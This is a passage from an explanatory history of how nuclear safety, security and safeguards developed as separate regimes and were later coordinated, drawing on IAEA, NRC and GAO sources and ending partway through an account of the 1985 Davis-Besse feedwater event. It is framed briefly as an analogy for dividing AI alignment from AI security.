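# Nuclear safety, security and safeguards: how they grew apart and were later managed together

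## What safety, security and safeguards each guard against

Nuclear safety, nuclear security and nuclear safeguards are three systems of rules and institutions that protect people from the materials used in nuclear power. Safety guards against accidents, security against theft and sabotage, and safeguards against a government taking material from its own civilian programme to make weapons. Governments and engineers built the three separately, although all of them concern the same uranium and plutonium and often the same buildings. Some people who work on artificial intelligence now ask whether their field is repeating this division by separating AI alignment from AI security. Alignment means making a system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend, and security means protecting models and the computers they run on against theft, tampering and unauthorised access.

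The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, is the main international body for all three. It applies safeguards and publishes safety standards and security guidance. Two groups of experts advise its Director General: the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) and the Advisory Group on Nuclear Security (AdSec). Their reports express their own opinions, which the IAEA and its member states may not share. Practitioners use "3S" to mean treating safety, security and safeguards together. Norway has adopted this aim as national policy in its government's *The interface between safety, security and safeguards*.

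### Accidents, attackers and governments

Safety guards against unintended harm from equipment, nature and human error. INSAG's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (IAEA, 2010) includes earthquakes, floods, burst pipes, fires, lost power supplies and workers who apply a procedure wrongly among its examples. Because nobody plans these events to exploit a plant's weaknesses, engineers can study them with testing and statistics. The company that runs the plant, known as the operator, carries the main responsibility, while a regulator sets the requirements, grants the licence and inspects. Success has a fairly exact meaning. The operator works out a "design basis accident", which the plant has to withstand, and shows by cautious calculation that it would have no unacceptable radiological effect inside or outside the site.

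Security guards against people who intend to steal or do damage and who will look for ways around any defences. The operator is responsible for protecting the site only up to a point. A company has no intelligence service or army, so the state assesses how dangerous the likely attackers are, stands ready to send reinforcements and, in the worst case, retakes the plant by force. Security succeeds if barriers and guards can defeat attackers up to a strength the state has specified, or delay them until the police arrive. This is harder to observe than a good safety record, because a decade without an attack at a well-guarded plant may mean that the guards deterred attackers or that nobody ever planned an attack.

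Safeguards guard against the state itself. A government that wants a bomb could order its operator to hand over plutonium and its regulator to keep quiet, so the checking has to come from outside. Safeguards agreements give the IAEA a legal right to inspect, which it does not have in safety or security. The IAEA's *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, a 2023 joint report by AdSec and INSAG, describes the agency's reviews in those two fields as voluntary services that a state must request.

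Safeguards inspectors look for "diversion". For a state that has put all its nuclear material under safeguards, the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines this as removing material from peaceful activities for weapons "or for purposes unknown". Inspectors who find that a state has taken material out of peaceful use therefore do not also have to prove that it was meant for a bomb programme.

Safeguards succeed if they detect diversion early enough for other governments to react. Seals and cameras cannot physically prevent diversion, and they deter it only if a government expects to be caught. The IAEA reports its conclusions about each state every year, and their strength depends on what the state has agreed to. For 2024, it concluded only that the specific items under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan had stayed in peaceful use, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards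 strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) volunteer some of their facilities for safeguards and may withdraw material under the terms of their agreements. A safeguards conclusion about a French plant is therefore much weaker than one about a Japanese plant, because Japan's agreement covers all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities.

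The boundary between safety and security is a working convention. The IAEA (2022) says in its safety and security glossary that there is no exact distinction between the two general terms, and it describes safety as concerned with harm from radiation whatever the cause. By that description, sabotage of a reactor is also a safety matter, because an attack that disables the cooling system leaves the fuel as hot as an accidental failure would. In everyday use, however, practitioners distinguish the two by intent.

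### A reactor and a plutonium store

Suppose a country without nuclear weapons has two nuclear sites. One is an ordinary power reactor that runs on low-enriched uranium, in which only a few per cent of the uranium is the readily fissile kind, uranium-235. The other stores sealed cans of plutonium oxide, which a chemical plant has separated from used fuel.

Splitting uranium in a reactor leaves intensely radioactive products that keep giving off heat after shutdown. If cooling stops for long enough, the fuel melts and may release them. Safety engineers therefore concentrate on pumps, pipes and power supplies. A saboteur could deliberately cause the same accident by attacking this equipment, without having to steal anything. Safety specialists work out which equipment has to survive, and security staff guard the places that contain it, known as vital areas.

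An intruder would gain much less from theft. Unused fuel of this kind would have to go through an enrichment plant before it could be used in a bomb, and the IAEA puts it in the lowest of its three categories for protection. Used fuel contains plutonium, but a thief would need heavy shielding to avoid a quickly fatal dose of radiation and a chemical plant to extract the plutonium. INSAG therefore named sabotage as the chief security concern at power plants. It made an exception for plants that use fresh mixed oxide fuel, a blend of uranium and plutonium that lacks this radiation barrier because it has not yet been in a reactor. INSAG also recognised that high doses might not deter terrorists who are prepared to die.

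A government can take nuclear material from a reactor more easily than a thief can, because it owns or controls the cranes and transport casks and doesn't have to evade pursuit. It could remove used fuel and leave dummy assemblies in its place, or it could put undeclared uranium in the reactor, let the neutrons turn some of it into plutonium, and remove it again. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists both as methods inspectors should anticipate.

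At the plutonium store, theft is a greater worry than an accident. Safety staff guard against the escape of plutonium dust, which is dangerous to inhale, and against a chain reaction if too much material is brought too close together. Either accident could kill workers, but the store has no reactor core whose heat could spread radioactive material over a whole region. A thief could carry the plutonium, which would do him little harm in its can, and could use it in a bomb without enrichment or reprocessing. In the worst case that AdSec and INSAG describe, stolen plutonium is made into an improvised bomb and explodes far away, where no containment building at the original site can help. INSAG accepted that security at such stores may focus on theft and treat sabotage as secondary.

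Theft and diversion can look identical from inside the store, where both appear as a missing container of nuclear material. They differ in who ordered the removal, and therefore in who can be trusted to report it. An operator's own records may expose a dishonest employee, but they are of little use for detecting diversion by the government that licenses the operator until someone independent has checked them.

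### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means using several successive layers of protection, so that a single failure does not cause harm. In reactor safety, INSAG lists five: preventing faults, catching faults early, controlling the accidents the plant was designed for, limiting severe accidents, and reducing the effects of a release. For a leaking pipe, the first layer is good welding, the second is instruments that detect the leak, the third is emergency cooling, the fourth includes the containment building, and the fifth is plans to shelter or evacuate people nearby.

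The layers have to be independent to provide much protection. If one flood can disable both the emergency cooling and its electricity supply, the plant has fewer effective layers than it was designed to have.

Security specialists use the same phrase for the fences, locks, detectors and guards that an intruder would have to defeat one after another. INSAG put deterrence ahead of these layers, including threats of punishment and intelligence work that catches plotters early. Chance failures seldom defeat several layers at once, but an intruder can study the layers, and a helper on the staff may let him past several together.

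### Probabilistic safety assessment

A probabilistic safety assessment estimates how often combinations of failures would lead to an accident. Analysts begin with an initiating event, list the systems that ought to respond, and multiply the yearly frequency of the event by the probability that each response fails, given the failures before it. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a plant loses its grid connection once in 10 years, that both emergency generators then fail once in 1,000 times, and that the crew fails to restore power before the batteries run down once in 50 times. The frequency of this sequence is

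1/10 × 1/1,000 × 1/50 = 1/500,000 per year.

Adding up all the sequences that end in fuel damage gives the total for the plant. The difficult part is judging how failures depend on one another. If each generator fails to start once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. Analysts use a higher rate, such as the 1 in 1,000 above, because a flood or a batch of bad fuel can stop both.

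This method works poorly for deliberate attacks. Nobody has a reliable yearly frequency for them, and an attacker who knows the plant would cut the grid connection and wreck both generators on the same night, so the small probabilities of each failure can no longer be multiplied together. INSAG wrote in 2010 that security analysis was customarily deterministic, meaning that analysts assume a specified event and check whether the defences can handle it. By 2023 AdSec and INSAG saw elements of the probabilistic approach becoming useful in security, and they asked for more work on it.

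### Design basis threat

Nuclear security is planned around the design basis threat, a description of the attackers the operator must be able to defend against. The government decides how many attackers to assume, what weapons and explosives they carry, what they know about the site, and whether they have inside help.

The design basis threat is the security counterpart of the design basis accident. The operator derives the accident and the regulator reviews it, but the state defines the threat because it has the intelligence reports. The threat can also change within months, unlike the physics of a burst pipe. National forces may have to step in against attackers stronger than those the state has defined, such as in an assault that resembles an act of war. The design basis threat therefore limits what the operator has to pay for and practise, which gives both the operator and the state a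 reason to argue about where that limit lies.

### Material accountancy

Material accountancy is bookkeeping for uranium and plutonium. The operator takes the opening stock, adds what has arrived, subtracts what has left, and compares the result with a measured inventory. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for". In a store of sealed cans it should be zero, since inspectors can count the cans and check the seals. Accounting is harder in a plant that handles plutonium as powder or liquid, because measurements are never exact. If such a plant processed 800 kilograms between two inventories and measured it to within one per cent, 8 kilograms could go missing without exceeding the margin of error.

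Eight kilograms is also the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, the approximate amount with which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. The figure allows for losses in manufacture, so it is not the smallest mass that can sustain a chain reaction. The IAEA pairs it with a conversion time, an estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb components.

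| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium oxide, or unused mixed oxide fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 to 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Uranium below 20 per cent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

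The times are for a state that has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they leave out transport and final assembly. They help determine how often inspectors visit. A check every few months might be enough for used fuel at the reactor, but plutonium in the store could be made into bomb parts before the next visit.

Security rules use a different scale for plutonium. Two kilograms of unirradiated plutonium, a quarter of a significant quantity, is enough to put a site in the IAEA's highest protection category, plausibly because several small thefts can add up to enough for a bomb.

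Accountancy does not cover material that was never recorded, so in states with comprehensive safeguards agreements the IAEA also looks for undeclared material and activities anywhere in the country.

### Words that mislead

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has regulated civilian nuclear facilities in the United States since 1975, covers all three regimes. AdSec and INSAG list Canada, Sweden and the United Kingdom as also having a single regulator, whereas Australia and France divide the work between two. Older US documents use "safeguards" or "domestic safeguards" to mean protection against theft and sabotage, which is now called security. The NRC still uses the word this way in the label "Safeguards Information", which it puts on sensitive details of how a plant defends itself. However, its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards deals mainly with reactor safety. When the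 word appears in an American text, it helps to check whether it refers to theft and sabotage, a foreign government's misuse of nuclear material, or accidents.

Safety and security can also be hard to separate in translation. Participants at a 2018 IAEA meeting, whose discussions are reported in the IAEA's *The Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security Interface*, explained that some national languages have one word for both, which makes it harder to carry the agency's standards and guidance into national rules. In Spanish, for example, *seguridad* covers both ideas, so the IAEA's Spanish texts use *seguridad tecnológica* for safety and *seguridad física* for security.

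## 1946 to 2001: three sets of rules and three professions

Governments created each of the three regimes in response to a different fear, and the fears arose years apart. The first fear was that more countries would build atomic bombs.

### Safeguards and the bargain over nuclear trade

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada declared that they would share basic scientific literature on atomic energy only when it was possible to devise acceptable and reciprocal safeguards. David Fischer, a former Assistant Director General of the IAEA who wrote its history, identifies this in *Nuclear Safeguards* (2007) as the first public proposal for safeguards. In the meantime the United States relied on secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave ownership of the country's fissile material to a new government body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The journalist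 Ron Wolf, in *Cornerback Security* (1981), describes security in those years as largely an extension of wartime secrecy, meant to keep weapons information from the Eastern Bloc.

President Dwight Eisenhower took a different course in December 1953, when he proposed an international atomic energy agency to the United Nations. According to Fischer's *Looking back*, his chief purpose was to reverse the arms race. The agency would reduce American and Soviet stocks of fissile material until neither country had enough for a surprise knock-out blow. By 1957, when the agency was operating, neither this nor any of the other main tasks he had in mind was likely soon. A trade bargain survived, in which the United States would help other countries with civilian projects if they promised not to make weapons and admitted inspectors.

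Governments approved the IAEA's Statute in October 1956, and it came into force in July 1957. It requires the agency to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its assistance for a military purpose. A state may also ask for safeguards on its own activities. Fischer notes in *Safeguards* that the IAEA now works under this provision in most countries, though such a request once seemed odd. The agency set up its first safeguards system in 1961, when many governments still distrusted foreign inspectors.

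The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, made the exception the normal case. Each party without nuclear weapons promises not to acquire them and must accept IAEA safeguards. The agency produced a standard text for safeguards agreements in 1971. By March 1975, 44 states had concluded such an agreement, according to Coleman's mid-1970s law journal article *International Safeguards Against Non-Government Nuclear Theft*.

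Coleman complained that the IAEA and its members had designed the whole system around governments. If a state breaks its agreement, the IAEA can report it to the United Nations. This may embarrass a government, but it would have little effect on a gang with stolen plutonium. He saw one hint of a wider aim in the words "for purposes unknown" in the 1971 text, but he found no sanctions to match it. A US study of the agency, *IAEA and International Safeguards*, reached a similar conclusion from the Statute. The IAEA has no police powers, the Statute contains nothing on physical security, and states keep any function that the founders did not explicitly give the agency.

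### Safety as a national matter until Chernobyl

The IAEA's founders gave it the task of developing safety standards, but governments did not bind themselves to follow them. According to a 2023 report by AdSec and INSAG for the IAEA, no international agreement on nuclear safety existed in 1956, and for the next thirty years governments broadly regarded safety as their own responsibility.

Each country therefore built its own system, often in pieces. Vial (2021), who was deputy head of France's national safeguards authority, describes in *The French Touch of the 3S Concept* how the French government took up the topics one at a time and put a different administration in charge of each. In 1957 France signed the treaty creating Euratom, the European atomic energy community, which has its own safeguards inspectors. It created a licensing regime for nuclear installations in 1963 and passed an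 act on the protection and control of nuclear material in 1980.

The Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material over many countries, which made it hard to argue that reactor safety concerned only the country that owned the reactor. That September, governments adopted one convention requiring early warning of an accident and another providing for assistance to the affected country. The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994, and a convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste in 1997. Parties to the later two conventions meet regularly to review one another's performance.

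### Physical protection and the fear of theft

Physical protection began with the worry that somebody might steal enough material for a bomb. At first the AEC wrote few security rules for private companies in the United States. Wolf reports that it expected them to guard their uranium and plutonium carefully because losing any would cost them a lot of money. Coleman put the price of material suitable for weapons at $3,000 to $15,000 a kilogram, but a few kilograms might be worth far more to an extortionist.

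The IAEA convened a panel of experts in March 1972 and published their recommendations the same year. The panel recommended barriers, badges that are hard to forge, patrols, guards for shipments, and plans for recovering stolen material. The agency issued an updated version in 1975, which covered only theft and the recovery of stolen material, not sabotage, as AdSec and INSAG point out. The omission makes sense if the fear was of a bomb, since sabotaging a reactor does not give the saboteur one.

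Both documents were only advisory. Coleman explains that effective protection depends on police intelligence, which governments did not want to expose to outsiders, and that the IAEA did not want to become an international police force. He found few published rules on physical protection outside the United States. One specialist he cites said that Euratom countries lacked special transport precautions because hijackings were rare in Europe.

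The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material came into force in 1987. Its parties took on specific duties for international shipments. They also accepted the need to protect material in use or storage at home, but did not agree on how to do so. They did not agree to extend the convention to nuclear facilities until 2005.

| Agreement | Main regime | Agreed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
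| IAEA Statute | Safeguards | 1956 | 1957 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Safeguards | 1968 | 1970 |
| Physical protection of nuclear material | Security | 1979 | 1987 |
| Early notification of accidents | Safety | 1986 | 1986 |
| Assistance after accidents | Safety | 1986 | 1987 |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Safety | 1994 | 1996 |
| Spent fuel and radioactive waste | Safety | 1997 | 2001 |

Vial gives the historical order of the international rules as safeguards, safety and then security. The treaties only partly follow this order, because governments agreed to protect nuclear material in transit several years before Chernobyl persuaded them to make any treaty on safety.

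### The American argument over sabotage and theft

In the United States, the public argument began with sabotage. Florida Power and Light applied in the 1960s to build two reactors about 25 miles south of Miami. At the public hearing, Paul Siegel, a lawyer acting as a private citizen, asked the AEC to consider the possibility of an attack, particularly by Cuban forces, at the design stage, but the AEC refused.

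According to Deinken's 1974 law review note *Malevolent Acts and Nuclear Power*, the AEC argued that it was impracticable to predict an enemy attack and design against it, that defence against enemies was traditionally the military's job, and that too much of the relevant information was secret to allow a proper evaluation. It added that the containment building and rapid shutdown systems, designed for accidents, would also help in an attack.

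A federal appeals court agreed in 1968 that a company could not be expected to prove its plant would be safe from enemy attack throughout its life, because this would "stifle utterly the peaceful utilization of atomic energy". The AEC also wrote the exemption into its licensing rules, so applicants did not have to provide design features against attacks or sabotage by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". By 1974 the AEC was applying the exemption to the design of plants against any malevolent attack, whatever the attacker's allegiance.

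The AEC did require some protection against industrial sabotage, such as fences, locks and alarms. But while an applicant had to submit a safety analysis before construction, it had to submit a security plan only when it applied to operate the finished plant. Deinken objected that by then it was too late for some of the best measures. A 1973 industry standard recommended keeping openings in buildings to a minimum and examining the position of vital pipes and cables, which is much cheaper to do at the design stage than after construction. He also doubted that the AEC would turn down a company that had already paid for its plant, when a delay alone could cost $1 million to $5 million a month.

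The AEC had a reasonable case that catastrophic sabotage was improbable. A saboteur would have to disable several safety systems to melt a reactor core, and Deinken himself considered theft the greater danger. But the 1968 AEC study that dismissed catastrophic sabotage as "virtually incredible" considered only a saboteur acting alone.

Theft was becoming a public issue by then. In 1970 a letter writer threatened to destroy Orlando, Florida, with a hydrogen bomb unless he received $1 million, and enclosed a diagram of a device that an Air Force officer thought would probably work. According to Coleman, the AEC could tell the city that no shipment was missing, but it could not rule out small losses over a long period. City officials had collected the money before they learned that the writer was a 14-year-old boy.

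Theodore Taylor, a former weapons designer who advised the AEC, estimated that as little as 5 kilograms of plutonium could make a workable bomb. Drawing on such fears, Coleman applied an accounting tolerance of half a per cent to the 250,000 kilograms of plutonium that the civilian industry was forecast to own by the early 1980s, and concluded that thieves could take up to 1,250 kilograms worldwide without being discovered. This overstates the danger, because much of the plutonium would have been inside used fuel, which is hard to steal, and thieves would still have had to get past the guards.

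The AEC tightened its rules in December 1973 and asked five outside specialists to examine the problem. Their *Special Safeguards Study*, which used "safeguards" in the older American sense of security, called the danger "large and growing" and found the new rules inadequate. It cited urban terrorism, the spread of information about making bombs, and the growing number of people who had handled weapons-grade material. Senator Abraham Ribicoff released parts of the study in April 1974.

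A Senate report added an institutional explanation, that the AEC's regulatory division had not given security the same priority as reactor safety. Congress broke up the AEC that year, giving licensing to the new NRC and research to the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). It also created an office within the NRC for both the safety and the security of nuclear material.

In January 1976 the NRC began a special review of 15 licensed fuel facilities that held significant amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. ERDA joined in March, and *Joint ERDA-NRC Task Force on Safeguards* (1977) reports the results. The reviewers tested each facility against theft by a single dishonest employee in any position and by a group of three well-trained outsiders with legally obtainable weapons and possibly some inside help. Eight facilities could stop both, four could stop only the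 employee, one could stop only the outsiders, and two could stop neither.

The companies had mostly obeyed the existing rules, but those rules did not specify an attacker, so a plant could comply with all of them and still fail. The reviewers' two kinds of thief were in effect an early design basis threat.

The task force had no evidence that anyone was planning a theft, but as a matter of prudence it recommended protection against conspiracies among employees and against determined violent assault. Several of the larger companies argued that fighting off a violent assault was the government's job, and several licensees were worried enough to consider giving up work with such material. The task force expected the extra guards and barriers to make the plants look more like military reservations.

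The NRC went ahead and began to require defences against two or more insiders working with attackers who carried automatic rifles, recoilless rifles and high explosives, according to *The Non-State Adversary*, a chapter of a 1977 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress.

Actual incidents had been much milder. The same chapter gives a government count of 288 threats or acts of violence against American nuclear sites and offices between 1969 and 1975: 240 bomb threats, 14 bombings or attempted bombings, 22 cases of arson or suspicious fires, and 12 break-ins or other security breaches. The count was incomplete, and it came from a period with few reactors and little plutonium in commercial use, so it was a poor guide to the larger industry that people then expected.

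The Office of Technology Assessment did not examine how hard it would be to sabotage a reactor, because it considered the question peripheral to the spread of nuclear weapons. The 1976 review was also about theft. Reactor sabotage therefore received less scrutiny than plutonium theft, although a successful attack on a reactor could have endangered many people.

### Engineers, guards and accountants

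People in the three fields had different professional backgrounds. Engineers handled reactor safety, and they could publish their calculations, defend them at public licensing hearings and meet through the American Nuclear Society, founded in 1954. Security managers often came from the police, the armed forces or other government service. Michael Von Grey, who oversaw compliance with security rules at American weapons plants in 1981, was a former Treasury agent and a veteran of the nuclear Navy. In safeguards, material accountants worked with measurements, samples and statistics.

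Security specialists and nuclear material accountants shared a society, the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management, which had more than 700 members by 1981. Wolf reports that the programme at its meeting that summer ranged from logic trees for physical protection to a technique for measuring material by its gamma rays and heat. Their training was more separate. Around 1980 the US Department of Energy and the IAEA taught foreign officials to set up national controls on nuclear material in one course and to protect it physically in another, which Sandia Laboratories ran.

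Reactor staff could themselves be attackers. In May 1979 two trainee operators at the Surry plant in Virginia poured a caustic substance on stored fuel rods. Sabotaging a nuclear facility was then a federal crime only if prosecutors could prove intent to obstruct national defence, so a state court tried the men and convicted them of destroying part of the electrical grid. Congress made reactor sabotage a federal offence in 1980.

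Secrecy also kept the professions apart. An engineer who discovers a faulty valve wants every similar plant to know, but a security manager who circulates news of a faulty alarm may be telling a thief where to break in. AdSec and INSAG explain in the IAEA report that the need for confidentiality limited international exchanges about physical protection. Under safeguards, the state opens its records to the IAEA, which must protect any commercial secrets in them.

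The IAEA's organisation reflected these differences. Safeguards inspectors had their own department. The agency published a group of states' recommendations on physical protection as an information circular, and had no separate publication series for security until 2006.

A French operator still dealt with three sets of officials in 2021. Vial reports that the safety authority carried out more than 1,800 inspections a year. It covers hospitals and laboratories as well as power plants, and has to make its work public. Security officials in the energy ministry carried out about 150 inspections a year, under confidential arrangements based on the Defence Code. Euratom and the IAEA made 334 safeguards inspections in 2019. The French safeguards authority joined some of these inspections but had no inspectors of its own.

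### Three responses in the 1990s

IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi writes in the agency's *Nuclear Law* (2022) that governments built the legal framework largely by reacting to major events. After Chernobyl, Iraq and the Soviet collapse, each profession again dealt with its own problem.

Safety specialists responded to Chernobyl with treaties and the idea of "safety culture". INSAG introduced the term in its 1986 report on the accident and in 1991 defined it as the attitudes, among managers and staff, that give safety the attention its importance deserves. The idea drew attention to habits and management as well as equipment, but it was meant to address carelessness and complacency and offered little protection against a malicious employee.

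In 1991 inspectors discovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, which was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq had not declared the work, so accountancy had not detected it. In response, the IAEA's Board of Governors approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement, in 1997. States that accept it must report more of their nuclear research, manufacturing and trade, and let inspectors into more places, where they may take environmental samples. The extra reporting involves people and companies that had never dealt with safeguards, which may be one reason why states can be slow to put the protocol into national law. France signed its protocol in 1998 but did not pass the implementing act until 2016.

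The collapse of the Soviet Union revived the fear of theft. In 1994 German police seized about 360 grams of plutonium that had arrived at Munich airport on a flight from Moscow, and Czech police seized 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in Prague. Both amounts were far below the IAEA's significant quantities, but someone had evidently taken the material from a state's stocks. By the late 1990s governments could see that the physical protection convention needed strengthening.

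Abandoned radioactive sources from medicine, industry or the armed forces also began to turn up, often after radiation accidents. Such sources cannot make a nuclear explosion, and specialists treated them as a safety problem. According to AdSec and INSAG, the prevailing view was that the strongest sources were "self-protected", since their radiation would harm a thief, and that ordinary precautions against accidental exposure were enough. Few people considered that someone might steal a source to expose others to it.

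### Good reasons and historical accident

The separation is partly due to the nature of the work. Safeguards require outside inspectors, and no government would want to give them its police intelligence or a list of weak points in its guard force. Vial reports the French position that the principles behind the three regimes differ and should stay different, and that security is exclusively a matter for each state.

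Separate security and safeguards authorities can use the same records. In France, a single technical institute keeps the central accounts of civilian nuclear material. Security officials use them to know where the material is, and the safeguards authority uses them to prepare its declarations to the IAEA.

The case for separation is much weaker for safety and physical protection at a single reactor. The same company is responsible for both, and in the United States the same regulator supervised both. Guards and reactor engineers need different skills because they face different dangers, but the AEC knew that the two subjects overlapped, since it relied on equipment designed for accidents to limit the effects of an attack. Secrecy is a good reason to keep the size of a guard force out of a public hearing, but not to wait until the building is finished to consider the security of its doors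 and cable routes.

Timing probably explains more of the division. The AEC already had a licensing procedure that dealt with accidents when terrorism became a widespread public concern in the early 1970s, and it added security to that procedure afterwards. France also ended up with separate systems, but it too had made its laws one subject at a time, so its example doesn't show that the division was unavoidable.

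In late 1974 the AEC proposed security rules specifically for power reactors, and the NRC adopted them in 1977. By then many American reactors were already running or under construction, and their designers had not planned for the new guards, barriers and locked doors.

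## The 1980s: security measures that got in the way of reactor safety

In February 1977 the NRC adopted a security rule that required operators to protect every American power reactor against several well-armed attackers and against a dishonest employee in any position. They had two years to comply. *Additional Improvements Needed in Physical Security at Nuclear Powerplants* (1983), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, describes the usual result. A fence with alarms surrounded the plant. Inside it were locked vital areas, some with concrete walls and metal doors. To enter one, a person had to put a magnetic card into a reader. A computer then checked the person's permission, unlocked the door and kept a record.

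A door that delays a saboteur also delays a plant worker going to open a valve. The NRC's staff saw this difficulty while they were writing the rule. *Re-examination of Nuclear Power Plant Security Requirements Associated with the Internal Threat* (Taylor, 1992), a paper that the agency's executive director sent to the commissioners, reports that the staff considered requiring two people to be present whenever anyone was in a vital area, or letting each employee in only at set times. The NRC adopted neither measure. Soon after the rule came out, several events and inspection findings led the agency to issue a bulletin telling plant operators to make sure that locks did not stop people from getting in or out quickly in an emergency.

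The tampering at Surry in May 1979 pushed the NRC in the opposite direction. The culprits had permission to enter vital areas unescorted, so the agency made licensees commit to tighter controls, including regularly updated lists of who could go where. It also suggested dividing vital equipment among separate locked compartments, mainly to deter insiders, but this put more doors between operators and the equipment.

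A plant manager described one of the consequences to GAO. When an operator used his card to enter the control room, the computer recorded him as being there. If he ran out in an emergency and forgot to use the card, he could not enter any other vital area or get back into the control room, because the computer still listed him as inside it.

In March 1982, one of the NRC's regional offices set up a task force to study the problem at one plant, because its inspectors suspected that security was compromising safety at many plants. The task force found that the NRC's rules did not explain how security should work during an operational emergency. Operators did not have to assess whether their security plans would slow the emergency response, NRC inspectors did not check, and guards did not have to train for such emergencies.

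### Palladino's memo

Nunzio Palladino, the NRC's chairman, took up the matter in a memo to the agency's executive director on 16 August 1982. A fellow commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, had visited the San Onofre plant in California and found security so cumbersome that he wondered whether it affected safety. Palladino had seen signs of the same thing at Diablo Canyon, also in California, and at La Salle in Illinois. He described no case of security delaying an operator, so the memo is evidence only that two commissioners suspected a problem.

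Palladino asked the staff to find out which security requirements might harm safety and how, what other protective measures would do less harm, and which safety and security requirements duplicated each other, such as those for logging who had entered an area. He wanted people from both fields to do the work and asked for a plan and schedule in about a month.

He also wrote that the Commission did not think reactors had too much protection, and that any alternative should aim not to reduce a plant's overall security. His memo, like the other NRC papers on the subject, uses "safeguards" in the older American sense.

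Recent events gave him reason to be cautious. GAO counted 510 security events at American nuclear plants between 1976 and June 1982. Most were bomb threats, only three of which involved an actual device. But from 1980 onwards there were also 11 apparent cases of vandalism by employees in vital areas. These included cutting cables to safety equipment, closing valves to an emergency system while the plant was running, and tampering with a diesel generator.

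Locked doors did little to stop insiders, who often had access cards or could follow a colleague through an open door. In January 1982 an NRC official wrote that access controls "were never intended to be effective against the insider" and that the agency meant to replace or supplement them with checks on employees' integrity. If the NRC could establish that employees were trustworthy, it might relax some of the controls that slowed them down.

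### The joint committee and the insider rule

Robert Burnett, who directed the NRC's Division of Safeguards, circulated a draft charter for a joint committee in September 1982. Burnett (1982) wrote in *Safety/Safeguards Review Committee* that safety and security had identical goals, because both protected public health and safety, but that their measures could conflict. He proposed co-chairs from the offices responsible for reactors and for nuclear materials, with members from two regions and from the offices for research, inspection and the analysis of operating data. The executive director appointed a five-member committee in October.

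The draft charter asked for more than a list of troublesome locks. Burnett wanted the committee to consider why a plant needed separate locked compartments when it could treat a whole building as one vital area. He also asked whether walls built for safety or fire protection could serve security, and vice versa. The charter also covered the record of malicious acts by reactor employees, whom the NRC did not then require operators to screen.

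The committee finished its work in February 1983, and the NRC published its report as NUREG-0992 in May. Burnett (1983), in *Safety/Safeguards Relations*, counted five basic findings, including one on the proposed insider rule. The committee identified no clear safety problem due to security requirements, but it saw the potential for one, to varying degrees, at some plants. It traced this potential mostly to how individual operators had chosen to apply the rules. It also found that operators were not coordinating their security, operating and emergency plans well enough, and that the NRC did not require them to check that the plans were compatible.

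GAO's auditors visited three plants and reached similar conclusions. The lack of a clear problem was only mildly reassuring, because the security systems were only a few years old and few serious emergencies had tested them.

The committee recommended that the NRC require operators to review their security plans and procedures for effects on safety, give reasonable assurance that staff could reach vital equipment promptly, and say how far they could relax routine security in an emergency. But it also wanted to keep electronic searches of everyone entering a plant and to add psychological tests before employment.

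The "insider rule" was a package of proposals that the NRC was already preparing when Palladino wrote his memo. It covered the screening of employees and the choice and control of vital areas. Palladino mentioned it because it might loosen control over vital areas in exchange for other protection. The NRC published the proposals in August 1984, and they had different outcomes.

The proposal on vital areas introduced the "vital island", a single large locked area in place of many small ones. This confused the industry, because the NRC had suggested compartments only five years earlier. The agency dropped the term when it adopted the final rule in August 1986, but said operators could still combine vital areas if its staff approved. As a result of the committee's work, the rule required plants to allow rapid entry and exit in emergencies and gave operators the authority to suspend security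 measures at those times.

Screening took much longer. The NRC's staff first proposed a rule in 1977. After the 1984 proposal, the Commission considered issuing only a policy statement, but eventually adopted a rule in April 1991. From April 1992, before letting anyone enter a plant unescorted, operators had to investigate the person's background and assess them psychologically. Afterwards they had to watch for worrying changes in the person's behaviour. While the rule was pending, Congress required criminal record checks, and the NRC adopted rules on drug use and fitness for duty.

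With these checks in place, Taylor proposed in 1992 to relax some of the requirements on keys, access lists and responses to door alarms. He estimated that a typical site could then manage with three to five fewer security staff. The exchange came about ten years after Palladino had mentioned it, and by then the NRC had a serious incident to consider.

### Davis-Besse, 9 June 1985

Davis-Besse is a power reactor on the Ohio shore of Lake Erie, then run by the Toledo Edison Company. Pressurized water carries heat from its core to two steam generators, where a separate supply of water, the feedwater, boils to drive the turbine. Without feedwater, the steam generators boil dry and the core loses its normal means of cooling, which it needs even after the reactor shuts down. The plant therefore had two emergency feedwater pumps, both driven by steam.

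The NRC's investigation report, *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985), reconstructs the night's events from computer records and interviews. The reactor was running at 90 per cent power when the feedwater problems began.

| Time (a.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1:35:00 | One of the two main feedwater pumps runs too fast and stops. |
| 1:35:30 | High coolant pressure triggers an automatic shutdown of the reactor. |
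| 1:35:37 | Both main steam valves have closed without good reason, which cuts off steam to the other main pump. |
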